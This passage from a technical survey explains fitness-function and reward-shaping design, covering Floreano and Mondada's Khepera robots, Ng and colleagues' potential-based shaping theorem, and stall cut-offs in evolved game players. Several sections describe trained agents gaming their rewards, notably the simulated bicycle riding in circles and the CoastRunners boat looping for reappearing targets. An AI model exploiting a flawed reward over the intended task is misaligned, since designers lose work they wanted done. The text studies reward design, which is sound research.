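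The best robots also drove with the six-sensor side in front, although the fitness formula rewarded both directions equally. Robots that drove the other way got stuck in corners that their two rear sensors failed to detect. Floreano and Mondada report in *Evolutionary Neurocontrollers for Autonomous Mobile Robots* that the highest fitness was 0.3. A score of 1 would have required driving straight at full speed in open space, which the corridor did not allow.

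The evolved controllers also worked in new surroundings with different lighting and objects of other shapes and colours. Unlike Zipor's bots, they had no clock and began each trial in a different place, so they could not rely on memorised movements.

The simulated robots that Trianni and López-Ibáñez evolved with the product did less well. At corners they rotated on the spot, always in the same direction whichever way the maze turned. They became trapped in parts of the maze and covered less than 20% of it. A robot close to a wall already scores almost nothing, so rotating at a corner barely lowers its score, and the quickest way to turn is also the best for the score. The problem was that the score did not measure how much of the maze the robot covered.

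Trianni and López-Ibáñez then used multiobjective evolution, treating driving and avoiding walls as separate objectives. Some of the robots followed a wall, which was slower but took them through much more of the maze. It is unclear why Floreano and Mondada's robots completed laps with the product. The later simulation used a different robot and maze, left out the square root, and lacked the recurrent connections that fed the previous motor outputs back into the original network.

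### A charger that earned no points

In the second experiment, Floreano and Mondada removed the straightness term, leaving V(1 − i), and gave the robot a simulated battery that lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds. They simulated the battery because the experiment would have taken about six years with the real one, instead of ten days. They placed the robot in a 40 by 45 cm arena with a lamp in one corner. The floor under the lamp was black, and driving onto it recharged the battery at once. The robot could sense the light, the colour of the floor and its battery level. A trial ended when the battery ran out or after 150 steps.

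The robot scored nothing for reaching the charger, and steps on the black floor did not count towards its score. The total was always divided by 150, however long the robot lasted. A robot that never recharged could therefore score at most 50/150, or 0.33, whether it drove or spun. One that recharged could keep scoring for up to 150 steps, and Floreano and Mondada estimated that the highest achievable score was about 0.7. Lasting longer raised the score only if the robot kept moving, because one that parked on the charger would last 150 steps but score zero.

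After 240 generations, the best robot crossed the arena in long, nearly straight lines and returned to the charger when about a tenth of its battery remained. It then immediately turned around and left. It avoided the charger when its battery was full and drove straight there when the battery was low. When the experimenters switched off the lamp, it drove in circles for its last 18 steps, probably searching for the light. When they moved the lamp to another corner, it went to the lamp instead of the charger.

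The formula still did not favour driving over spinning. A robot that spun in the middle of the arena and visited the charger before each battery ran out could have scored as well as one that drove from wall to wall. Early in evolution, however, a robot crossing the arena would sometimes pass over the charger by accident and earn points for longer, which a spinning robot would not. This may be why the robots evolved to drive in straight lines, although the formula gave no credit for it.

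### How much a simple score can do

Like Nelson and colleagues, Floreano and Mondada worry that detailed fitness functions build in the designer's own ideas. They add that writing one takes trial and error even for a simple task. With a general score, the robot's body and surroundings determine what it must do to succeed. The charger experiment supports them on one point, since robots can evolve to return to a charger even when the fitness function has no term for doing so.

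But the designers had moved much of the guidance from the formula into the surroundings. They chose a battery that lasted a third of the longest trial, put a lamp above the charger and gave the robot sensors to find it. They also changed the network and the arena, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the simpler formula.

When Floreano and Mondada put small obstacles in the arena from the beginning, the robots did not learn to return to the charger regularly. Adding the obstacles only after the robots had learned to find the charger helped a little, but after almost 1,000 hours the best robots could reach it from only a few starting positions.

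Floreano and Urzelai went further and gave credit only for the final result. Their Khepera had to drive over a black area to switch on a light, then go to a grey area under the light. It earned one point for each step it spent there while the light was on. A robot that completed only part of the sequence scored zero, but controllers that could perform the whole task still evolved. Some early controllers presumably completed the sequence by accident.

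### Penalising necessary turns

Meliani, Slimani and Khoulji (2026), in *NEAT-NC*, penalise steering in a score that is a sum. They used NEAT to evolve simulated robots that had to get through mazes, two of which contained moving obstacles. The score combines:

- 5,000 points for reaching the goal, plus 5 for each step left out of 1,000
- credit for distance moved toward the goal, with an equivalent loss for moving away
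- 10 points for being in a zone near the goal
- −100 for a collision, which ends the trial
- −0.05|ω| at each step, where ω is the turning speed

If ω stays between −1 and 1, turning as sharply as possible for all 1,000 steps subtracts only 50 points, the same as arriving ten steps later. Circling would earn little even without the steering penalty, because the credit for movement nearly cancels over each loop. The penalty therefore mainly helps to choose between otherwise similar routes. It doesn't prevent a robot from gaining points by waiting near the goal before finishing, because the formula as written gives 10 points for every step in the zone there and subtracts only 5 for each step of delay.

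The robots reached the goal in 93%, 100% and 70% of runs in the three mazes, compared with 66%, 47% and 23% for ordinary NEAT. However, Meliani and colleagues did not test their method without the steering penalty. Their robots also sensed the direction of the goal, whereas the ordinary NEAT robots received only eight distance readings. The better results could have come entirely from this extra information about the goal.

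A steering penalty discourages a necessary turn when the robot loses more points by turning than it can gain afterwards. At 0.05 points per step, a bend that takes 20 steps of full steering loses the robot 1 point, which it regains with a short drive toward the goal. At 5 points per step, the same bend would lose it 100 points, as many as hitting the wall. If the next stretch of corridor also led away from the goal, an early controller that made the turn and got no further would score worse than one that crashed.

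The Khepera formula never subtracts points, so a robot only stops gaining them while it turns. Floreano and Mondada tested this on a larger robot, the Koala, in a scaled-up version of the corridor. The Koala had to rotate in place at one corner that the Khepera had been able to drive around without stopping. Rotating at full speed scored zero, but the robot could gain points again after the turn. They started with controllers that had evolved on the Khepera for 106 generations. After about 30 more generations on the Koala, the best controllers completed full laps and scored about as well as they had on the Khepera.

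## A simulated bicycle that rode in circles

The Khepera's score treated all directions of travel alike, but an agent that has to reach a particular place usually gets credit for approaching it. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used reinforcement learning to teach a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. The bicycle earned credit for riding toward the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it ended up riding in circles.

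A year later, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) described a form of partial credit that removes the gain from circling without changing which behaviour is best. Evolution can't make full use of it, because when each trial gets a single score, the credit becomes either an ordinary distance-to-goal score or a constant that gives no guidance.

### Learning to balance, then to steer

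The agent had to learn to balance the bicycle as well as steer it. Randløv (1998) describes the balancing in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, a Danish magazine article. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's tilt, the speed and acceleration of that tilt, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. Its only feedback was a penalty when the bicycle fell.

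Every early ride ended in a fall, so each one gave the agent something to learn from. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres, but on average the agent could balance for 1,000 seconds after about 500 falls.

*Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the goal was 1,000 metres away and that a beginner falls within 7 metres, so an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal would have received almost no reward. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding toward it. Klassen quotes their account of the first attempts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), a set of slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and the reward function did in fact reward this.

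On each lap of a circle that size, the bicycle gets 40 to 100 metres closer to the goal and then moves the same distance away. If the credit was proportional to the distance gained, ten laps of the largest circle earned as much credit as riding all the way to the goal.

Randløv and Alstrøm then tied the credit to the bicycle's heading. The agent got the largest reward when it pointed straight at the goal and a penalty when it pointed away. Over a full circle the bicycle points in every direction for about the same time, so circling still gives a net reward unless the penalties for pointing away outweigh the rewards for pointing toward the goal.

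In *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, Cook later complained that a reinforcement-learning approach had needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line. Cook's own two-neuron network could steer a bicycle toward a goal. Scoring a simple controller like this and the circling one with the same reward would show whether the reward or the training caused the circling.

### How circling can be worth more than arriving

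Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. It multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99 after one step and about 0.37 after a hundred. Discounting also keeps totals finite when a task has no end. With the same γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100.

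Suppose the goal is 10 steps away along a straight track. Reaching it pays 10 and ends the ride, each step closer pays 1, and each step away pays 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, riding straight to the goal is worth

(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹) + 10 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.6 + 9.1 = 18.7

Going one step forward and one step back forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

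An agent one step from the goal would still turn around, because finishing from there is worth 11 and continuing to shuttle is worth 49.7. The prize for reaching the goal would have to be about 49 for finishing to be the better choice.

The result also depends on the discount factor. At 0.95, riding straight is worth 14.3 and shuttling 10.3, so the same credit does no harm. A designer who tested the reward with a lower discount factor might not notice the flaw until someone raised the factor.

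The obvious fix is to subtract 1 for each step away from the goal. Shuttling then earns only 0.5, well below the 18.7 for riding straight. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* tasks, which are simulated navigation tests, use this kind of credit. At each step the agent gets its previous distance from the goal minus its current distance, multiplied by a constant, so it loses as much by retreating as it gained by advancing the same distance.

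The remaining half point comes from discounting. The agent gains a point for the step forward and loses one for the step back, but the loss comes a step later, so it counts for slightly less.

### Credit for a change in potential

Ng and colleagues found a formula that removes even this small profit. The designer attaches a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s, which describes the agent's current situation. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

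F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A simple choice for Φ is the negative of the distance to the goal, so Φ rises as the agent gets closer. The theorem holds for any Φ, so adding the extra credit never changes which controllers are best.

The proof is short. Assume that γ is below 1, that the task goes on forever and that the potentials stay within fixed limits.

1. The agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its credit for moving from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ is γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ).
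2. Discounting multiplies this credit by γᵗ, so the move adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ) to the total.
3. The next move adds γᵗ⁺²Φ(sₜ₊₂) − γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁). Its second term cancels the first term of the move before.
4. After N moves, only the two ends are left: γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).
5. As N grows, γᴺ shrinks toward zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀).
6. The agent's starting state does not depend on anything it does later. The credit therefore changes every controller's total by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

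If chance affects the ride, the cancellation holds for each possible ride and therefore for the average. Klassen points out that the credit shifts all controllers' scores equally, so nearly best controllers remain nearly best. This matters because training rarely finds the very best one.

Klassen's slides prove the theorem by another route, which shows what happens to the agent's estimates. Let Q(s, a) be the most the agent can expect to earn if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

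Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward for the move, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with the extra credit, so the new value of each action is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the same.

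On the 10-step track, let Φ be the negative of the distance. A step from 10 to 9 then earns −0.99 × 9 + 10 = 1.09, and the step back earns −0.99 × 10 + 9 = −0.90. The table compares three behaviours under this credit and the earlier versions.

| Behaviour | Prize only | 1 for each step closer | Also −1 for each step away | Φ = minus distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riding straight to the goal | 9.1 | 18.7 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
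| Shuttling forever | 0 | 50.3 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Standing still forever | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Each entry in the last column is 10 more than the matching entry in the first, because the starting potential is −10. Shuttling and standing still are both worth 10 points, so the agent gains nothing by moving back and forth. Arriving is worth 9.1 points more than either.

### Why other forms of credit are risky

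Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based credit is the only kind guaranteed to be safe when the designer knows nothing about the task. For any other form of credit, some task exists in which it makes an inferior behaviour look best. Such credit can still be harmless in a particular task, as it was on the track when the discount factor was 0.95 and only steps closer to the goal were rewarded.

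A short argument shows why. Take any rule F for giving credit, and add up only the discounted credit, leaving out the ordinary reward.

Suppose the total credit, F, depends on what the agent does, and a task's ordinary reward happens to be −F/2. Adding the credit makes the total reward +F/2. Each controller's total reward therefore changes sign, and the worst controller becomes the best.

Suppose instead that the total from each state is the same whatever the agent does, and call it V(s). A single move earns F and leaves γV(s′) still to come, so V(s) = F + γV(s′). Rearranging gives F = V(s) − γV(s′), which is potential-based credit with Φ = −V. Credit that can never change the ranking must therefore have this form.

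The argument holds for any ordinary reward, but a designer who knows the task has more freedom. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) notes that if the designer knows how likely each action is to lead to each state, credit that averages the same for every action in every state is also harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) identifies all the changes to a reward that leave the best controllers of a given task unchanged.

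### Choosing the potential

The theorem also holds for useless potentials. The best potential would be the most the agent could still earn from each state. On the track with only the prize, that is 10 × 0.99ᵈ⁻¹ at distance d, or about 9.1 at the start. With this potential, a step forward from the start earns 0 and a step back loses 0.18, so the agent could tell a good move from a bad one without looking ahead. But a designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is a rough guess.

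Ng and colleagues made such a guess for an agent crossing a square grid to the opposite corner. Each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction, and the agent lost 1 point per step. They estimated how many points it would still lose by dividing the number of squares to the goal by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential. They also tried half that potential to see how much a worse guess would matter.

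In another version the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here they based the potential on the number of flags collected. With t as an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly and n as the number of flags collected so far, it was

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of t. The 0.5 reflects an assumption that the agent is, on average, halfway to its next flag. Returning to an old flag earns no more credit, because the agent's flag count doesn't change.

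Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a designer can get the same effect without changing the reward. Methods such as Q-learning begin with an estimated value for each action in each state, often zero. If the designer instead sets each starting estimate to the state's potential, the agent makes the same updates as one that started from zero and received the extra credit. With many common ways of choosing actions, the two agents also behave identically. Potential-based credit therefore works like a first guess about the value of each state, which the agent corrects as it gains experience.

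### Trouble with the discount factor

This equivalence helps explain why a sensible potential can still slow learning. Suppose the goal is 1,000 steps away, Φ is minus the distance and the discount factor is 0.99. A step closer then earns 10.99 and a step away earns 9.01. An agent that has just started to learn may ride away first and, because that move earned a reward, favor it over moves it hasn't tried. In Wiewiora's terms, the agent begins with an estimate of −1,000 for every action at the starting position, so whichever action it tries first then gets a higher estimate than the rest.

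Adding 1,000 to every potential fixes this at the start, where a step closer now earns 0.99 and a step away loses 0.99. But it moves the problem to the other end of the track. Two steps from the goal, the potential is 998, and a step closer earns 0.99 × 999 − 998, or about −9. The theorem holds in both cases, because it concerns the best behaviour, not how long the agent takes to find it.

In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues ran into instability from discounting when they taught a simulated two-legged robot to run, as they report in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. Their basic reward gave credit for following commands to move and turn at given speeds, and penalized jerky movement and excessive force. They added credit for staying upright, keeping the body near a set height and holding the legs straight and symmetrical. One group of robots received this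 added credit directly, at every step, for having good posture. Another received it through a potential, so that only improvements in posture earned credit. They trained ten robots of each kind, and ten more with the basic reward alone.

Earlier studies had often found that potential-based credit made learning much faster, but mostly on grids and other simple problems. Here it made learning only slightly faster. Its clearer benefit was that it was easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied its weight from a tenth to ten times the tuned value, the robots performed much the same. With large direct credit, the robots concentrated on posture and ran worse. Credit for staying upright hurt performance the most, because a running robot naturally leans and sways.

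Robots trained on the basic reward alone ran with their legs turned inward, and their trials often ended early during fast turns. Both kinds of posture credit corrected this. In theory, the potential-based credit cannot change which way of running is best, so the basic reward was adequate, and the credit must have helped by keeping training from getting stuck on a worse way of running.

Jeon and colleagues did change the formula, though. They found that training was more stable when they set γ to 1 in the posture credit, while keeping a discount factor of 0.99 for the agent's total. This gives up the theorem's guarantee, but the loss is small and easy to calculate. Repeating the proof with this mismatch leaves

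−Φ(s₀) + 0.01 × [Φ(s₁) + 0.99Φ(s₂) + 0.99²Φ(s₃) + …]

Apart from the constant, this is the same as rewarding good posture directly at one-hundredth of the weight, which may partly explain why the weight mattered so little. Even with the weight at ten times its tuned value, the credit could pull the best behaviour toward good posture only as strongly as direct credit at a tenth of the tuned value. The same mismatch produced the half point left over on the track when each step closer earned 1 and each step away lost 1.

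Shaping may also be unnecessary with better training methods. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning* notes that later algorithms learned the bicycle task without it. The controllers in that paper learned through a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks and could follow slaloms, lane changes and full circles at 2 to 7 metres per second.

### When a trial ends before the goal

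The proof relied on the final term, γᴺΦ(s_N), shrinking to zero. In a trial that ends after a limited number of steps, the term may still be large, and it depends on where the agent ends up.

Grześ gives an example with two places where a trial can end. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent starts at a potential of 0, one move from either. With a discount factor of 0.99, it earns 990 points for ending at the first and 109.9 for ending at the second. The agent therefore learns to go to the wrong place, and would for any discount factor above about 0.10.

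A time limit creates the same problem, because the trial can end in any state. Suppose a robot has 8 steps, the goal is 10 steps ahead, and a parcel 2 steps behind is worth 3 points. The robot can't reach the goal in time, so the best it can do is fetch the parcel. With undiscounted credit, where Φ is minus the distance to the goal, driving forward for all 8 steps earns 8 points. Fetching the parcel and then driving forward for 6 steps earns 3 points for the parcel and 4 for ending 4 steps closer to the goal, a total of 7, so the robot scores more by ignoring the parcel.

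Grześ's solution sets the potential to zero in the state where a trial ends. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent only passes through it. In the parcel example, the last step now adds the remaining distance to the robot's total. The robot that drives forward gets 8 + 2 = 10, and the one that fetches the parcel gets 7 + 6 = 13, which restores the right order. Cancelling only the credit for the last move would not always be enough, because the states just before the end can have misleading potentials too.

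The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* give a version of the theorem in which the potential can change between time steps. The potential can then equal minus the distance until the time limit, when it becomes zero.

### What is left for evolution

Most evolutionary trials end at a time limit, and the designer normally adds up credit without discounting. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, the total credit is the starting distance minus the final distance, as it is for any step-by-step score that subtracts credit for retreating. Circling earns nothing, but the score is equivalent to plain distance-to-goal fitness, which can still lead a robot into a dead end. The theorem's guarantee also doesn't apply, because the final potential isn't zero.

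Setting the final potential to zero restores the guarantee, but the reward for progress no longer guides selection. For example, three robots start 10 metres from the goal. One never moves, one ends 4 metres away, and one shuttles back and forth and ends where it started. They earn 0, 6 and 0 for progress, and the final adjustment adds 10, 4 and 10, so all three score 10. Selection between them is as random as it would be with a reward for success alone.

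Reinforcement learning avoids this because the agent receives the credit during the trial. It can learn that a step forward was a good move long before the final adjustment, which then keeps it from valuing progress for its own sake. An evolutionary algorithm that receives only the total lacks this information. Wiewiora's alternative doesn't help either, because a network that turns sensor readings directly into movements has no value estimates to initialise.

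This kind of credit can therefore help evolution only if the designer leaves the final potential in the score and accepts that doing so may change which behaviour scores best. The designer can limit that risk by making the reward for success larger than any possible difference in final distance. In the parcel example, raising the parcel's value from 3 points to 5 would be enough, because fetching it and then driving forward would earn 9 points against 8.

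The idea of a potential is still useful for finding faults in a fitness function. Meliani and colleagues, for example, gave their maze robots 10 points for every step in a zone near the goal. Treating the zone as a potential would mean adding 10 points when the robot enters and subtracting 10 when it leaves, so waiting there would earn no points.

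## A racing boat that circled for points, and how Sonic agents were paid

The simulated bicycle rode in circles because its designers rewarded it for approaching the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. A boat in a racing game later circled because the targets it hit for points kept reappearing.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained a reinforcement-learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people would try to finish quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents.

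The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Even so, it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

The search therefore worked, but it was maximizing the wrong score. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as shaping that made circling the best behaviour, which can happen when shaping is not potential-based. But the points came from the game's own score, which Risi and Togelius consider harder to exploit than a score the designer puts together.

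### The price of finishing

An example with invented numbers shows why it is hard to offer a boat more points than it can collect from reappearing targets. Suppose the boat can complete the race in 100 seconds and earn 400 points along the way, or circle in the lagoon and earn 30 points every 8 seconds, which is 3.75 per second. The trial ends when the boat finishes or after 300 seconds.

A boat that circles for the whole trial earns 1,125 points, so racing straight to the finish would be better only if the prize for finishing exceeded 725 points. In a 600-second trial, the prize would have to exceed 1,850 points. Without a time limit or discounting, no prize would be large enough.

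Even a huge prize for finishing doesn't make the boat finish promptly, because it can circle for 200 seconds before racing and earn 750 points more than by racing at once, whatever the prize is. To prevent this, the designer has to stop the targets from reappearing or subtract more than 3.75 points per second.

Clark and Amodei suggested having the agent imitate human players, asking people to rate its behaviour, and training it on many similar games so it could infer what racing games usually reward. They did not report trying any of these on the boat.

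For a race, the designer can also give credit for progress along the track. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, did this with simulated model cars. At each step, a car's reward was half the change in its position along the centre line, divided by the length of the track. Driving backward gave a negative reward, so a loop back to the same point earned nothing overall. The car also earned 1 for completing a lap and lost 1 for crashing.

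With this credit, the cars lapped an empty track in 8.5 seconds, compared with 10.7 for cars that received only the lap and crash rewards. When Evans and colleagues scattered obstacles on the track, the average lap was still faster, at 10.0 seconds against 11.1, but the share of laps completed fell from 99.8% to 95.8%.

### Rewarding Sonic for running right

Progress along a line is a good measure on a racetrack, where the way to the finish is always forward. In the Sonic the Hedgehog video games, the player runs and jumps through a landscape seen from the side, mostly toward the right, but sometimes has to go left first to advance.

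In *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), Nichol, Pfau and colleagues built a benchmark from 58 levels of three Sonic games. Agents could train on 47 levels and then had a million time steps on each of the other 11, at about 15 steps per second of play. An agent's total reward at any moment was proportional to its horizontal distance from the start, scaled so that reaching the end of any level gave 9,000 points. Finishing also earned a bonus that started at 1,000 points and fell steadily to zero at 4,500 steps, or about five minutes, when the trial ended.

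Going left lost exactly the reward that going right had earned, which penalised necessary detours. In Labyrinth Zone Act 2, the player has to run right, go back left for some distance, and then run right again. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get past the point where the detour began, and until then their total reward is lower than if they had stopped there.

Nichol and colleagues therefore changed the reward. An agent now earned credit only when it got further right than it had been in the same trial, and it lost nothing for going back. This is the closest-approach score, awarded step by step. They report a "sizable performance boost" but give no figure.

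The following path through an invented level, 100 metres long, shows how three kinds of progress credit treat a detour.

1. Sonic runs right from the start and meets a wall at 60 metres.
2. Sonic goes back left to a tunnel entrance at 20 metres.
3. Sonic runs right through the tunnel and passes under the wall at 60 metres.
4. Sonic continues to the end of the level at 100 metres.

| Part of the path | Net progress | Forward-only progress | Furthest point |
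| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Right, 0 to 60 m | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2. Left, 60 to 20 m | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Right, 20 to 60 m | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 4. Right, 60 to 100 m | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 140 | 100 |

Forward-only credit gives 40 extra points for the detour, and would give them again each time Sonic ran back and forth.

Net progress and furthest-point credit give the same total for the whole path but differ partway through. Suppose one agent stays at the wall and another has just reached the tunnel entrance when its trial ends. With net progress, the first scores 60 and the second 20, so evolution would discard the agent that had started the detour. With furthest-point credit, both score 60, so that agent has an even chance of surviving. But Nichol and colleagues point out that the changed reward still gives no information about when or how to go back.

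The delay makes this worse for reinforcement learning. A detour of 20 to 30 seconds takes 300 to 450 steps. Nichol and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for PPO, one of their methods. At that rate, a reward at the end of the detour is worth only 1% to 5% of an immediate one.

Four people who played each test level for an hour averaged 7,438 points. The best agent, which first trained with PPO on the 47 practice levels, averaged 3,128. Detours can't explain the whole gap, since the agents also had trouble with enemies, levers and swings.

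Another entrant was a script called JERK, which ignored the screen. It ran right for 100 steps, jumping at random. If its reward had not risen in that time, it went left for 70 steps and tried again. As training went on, it replayed its best runs more often. It averaged 1,904 points, ahead of PPO without practice levels (1,489) but behind Rainbow, a descendant of DQN (2,749).

On the Hydrocity Zone Act 1 level, Rainbow's final score was 867 in all three runs, which suggests that it kept getting stuck in the same place. JERK's final score there was 3,896. Its rule about going left may have helped, because the rule specified when to turn back and the reward did not. But this is only a guess, because the two methods differ in many other ways.

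In the public contest that followed, the winning team added exploration credit for reaching new screens, which an agent could earn by going left or right. According to OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), the team scored 4,692 out of 10,000, against 4,070 for the PPO baseline it built on. The team also switched to colour images and allowed more button combinations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the exploration credit.

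### Credit that depends on the past

Net progress depends only on where Sonic is before and after a step, but furthest-point credit also depends on the furthest point Sonic has already reached. Under furthest-point credit, a step right from 40 metres earns a reward on the way to the wall but nothing once Sonic has touched the wall and turned around.

This can make future reward hard to predict for a reinforcement-learning agent that estimates it from the screen, because the screen doesn't show the furthest point the agent has reached. Two identical screens can lead to different rewards, and the agent's estimate will be some average of the two. The designer can fix this by giving the agent its furthest point as an extra input. Evolved controllers don't have this problem, because they never have to predict the score.

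*OpenAI Retro Contest Analysis* (2018), one contestant's account, describes a possible example in which a Rainbow agent got past two spiked balls, failed to use a spring further on, went back to the left and then paced back and forth in front of the balls. The contestant thought the agent had learned that the balls could lower its score. Alternatively, the agent may have already collected the credit for that stretch, so crossing it again would have earned nothing until it passed its old record.

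### Early rewards in city streets

One number is enough to record how far an agent has got in a Sonic level, but a city has many routes to the same place, so Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, kept track of individual locations instead. Their DeepMind agent moved between Google Street View panoramas of London, Paris and New York, about 10 metres at a time. It had 1,000 steps to reach as many destinations as it could, one after another, and getting within 100 metres counted as arriving. The reward for arriving was proportional to the length of the shortest route from where the agent had received the destination, so a detour did not increase it.

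Destinations could be up to 5 kilometres away, and an untrained agent would rarely reach one. Mirowski and colleagues therefore gave early rewards within 200 metres of the destination. If R is the reward for arriving and d is the distance in metres, the early reward at a panorama between 100 and 200 metres away is

R × (200 − d)/100

The agent received the early reward only once per panorama, and only if its distance to the destination was falling. Each condition prevents a different way of collecting early rewards without arriving. If a panorama could give the reward more than once, the agent could move back and forth between one 150 metres from the destination and one 140 metres away, and get 0.6R on every second move. If the distance didn't have to fall, the agent could collect rewards along all the side streets around the destination.

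Mirowski and colleagues acknowledge that a longer path can still earn slightly more. On a street that leads straight to the destination, with a panorama every 10 metres, an agent earns 4.5R from the nine panoramas between 190 and 110 metres from the destination, and another R for arriving. A route with a slight bend might pass a tenth panorama, at 145 metres, and earn an extra 0.55R, or 10% more. The extra reward is limited because the agent eventually runs out of new panoramas, and a slower route leaves less time for later destinations. Mirowski and colleagues compared agents only on the rewards for arriving, so early rewards could not inflate the results.

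To make the task easier still, they began with destinations within 500 metres and gradually moved them further away. They didn't give early rewards over a larger area because they were concerned that the agent would then just follow the rising rewards and never learn to use the description of its destination.

They also trained an agent without telling it the destination. It learned to run in widening circles, which they considered reasonable, since it had no better way to search. A penalty for circling would have discouraged this search strategy.

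### Ending a trial that has stalled

If an agent gets credit for each bit of progress only once, circling earns it no extra reward. It can still use up the rest of its trial by circling or standing still, so a stall cut-off ends the trial when the agent stops making progress.

O'Connor, Lorentzen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies*, used a cut-off for simulated spaceships racing around a walled course. The ships have inertia, and touching a wall ends the trial. So does finishing the lap, making no progress for three seconds, or reaching the time limit. Each ship flies from two starting points, and its fitness is the sum of its scores from both. Each score is

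C^1.1 + min(B, 50) + (T + 75)^1.2

C is the percentage of the course completed, B is a bonus for flying fast, and T is the number of seconds by which the lap beats a reference time. T counts only if the ship finishes.

The speed bonus could have caused the same problem as the targets in CoastRunners. By flying in circles, a ship could have earned up to 50 points, as much as for completing the first 35% of the course. O'Connor and colleagues prevented this by giving the bonus only while the ship was making progress, so the cut-off mainly saves time. One run of the experiment, with 200 ships, two starting points and 1,000 generations, takes about 400,000 trials, so ending each trial one second earlier saves about 111 hours of simulated flight.

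All five runs produced ships that could complete the course. From one starting point, the average lap time fell from 58.3 seconds for the first successful ships to 42.5 for the best. O'Connor and colleagues did not try evolution without the cut-off, so the cut-off's effect is unknown.

Arza, Le Goff and Hart (2023), in *Generalized Early Stopping in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, tested a rule that ends a trial after 50 steps without horizontal movement. The rule comes from a program by Verma that uses NEAT to evolve players of Super Mario Bros. and scores them by how far right they get. On most of the seven levels tested, evolution with the rule clearly did better than evolution without it in the same computing time. On level 5-1 the rule made no difference, probably because enemies killed most players before they could get stuck.

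Verma's rule misses some stalling, since a player that paces back and forth is still moving. SethBling's *MarI/O*, which also evolves Mario players with NEAT, is stricter and resets the timer only when Mario reaches a new furthest point. If he last did so at frame f, the trial ends about (80 + f)/3 frames later. At 60 frames per second, a Mario that never moves gets less than half a second, while one that gets stuck after 30 seconds gets about 10 more. The extra time makes sense because a player that has got far is more worth waiting for than one that hasn't left the start.

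SethBling also subtracts half a point per frame from the distance in pixels and adds 1,000 points for finishing the level. *Optimizing Mario Adventures in a Constrained Environment* (2023) uses a similar time penalty and also rewards coins and distance. A time penalty is gentler than a cut-off. In SethBling's program, Mario loses 30 points by waiting one second, less than he gains by moving two blocks, so a short wait is worthwhile if it makes the next jump possible.

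### When a cut-off ends the wrong trial

The three-second rule suits the Xpilot course, where a ship never needs to stop or turn back. In Labyrinth Zone, a rule that ended a trial after three seconds without a new furthest point would end every trial in which Sonic attempted the detour. SethBling's rule would allow a 20-second detour only if it began at least 59 seconds into the trial, and a 30-second one only after 89 seconds. Verma's rule would allow the detour, because Sonic keeps moving, but it could end a trial during a necessary pause. In some Sonic levels, a lever throws an object into the air, and the player has to wait for the object to land back on the lever and launch Sonic over an obstacle.

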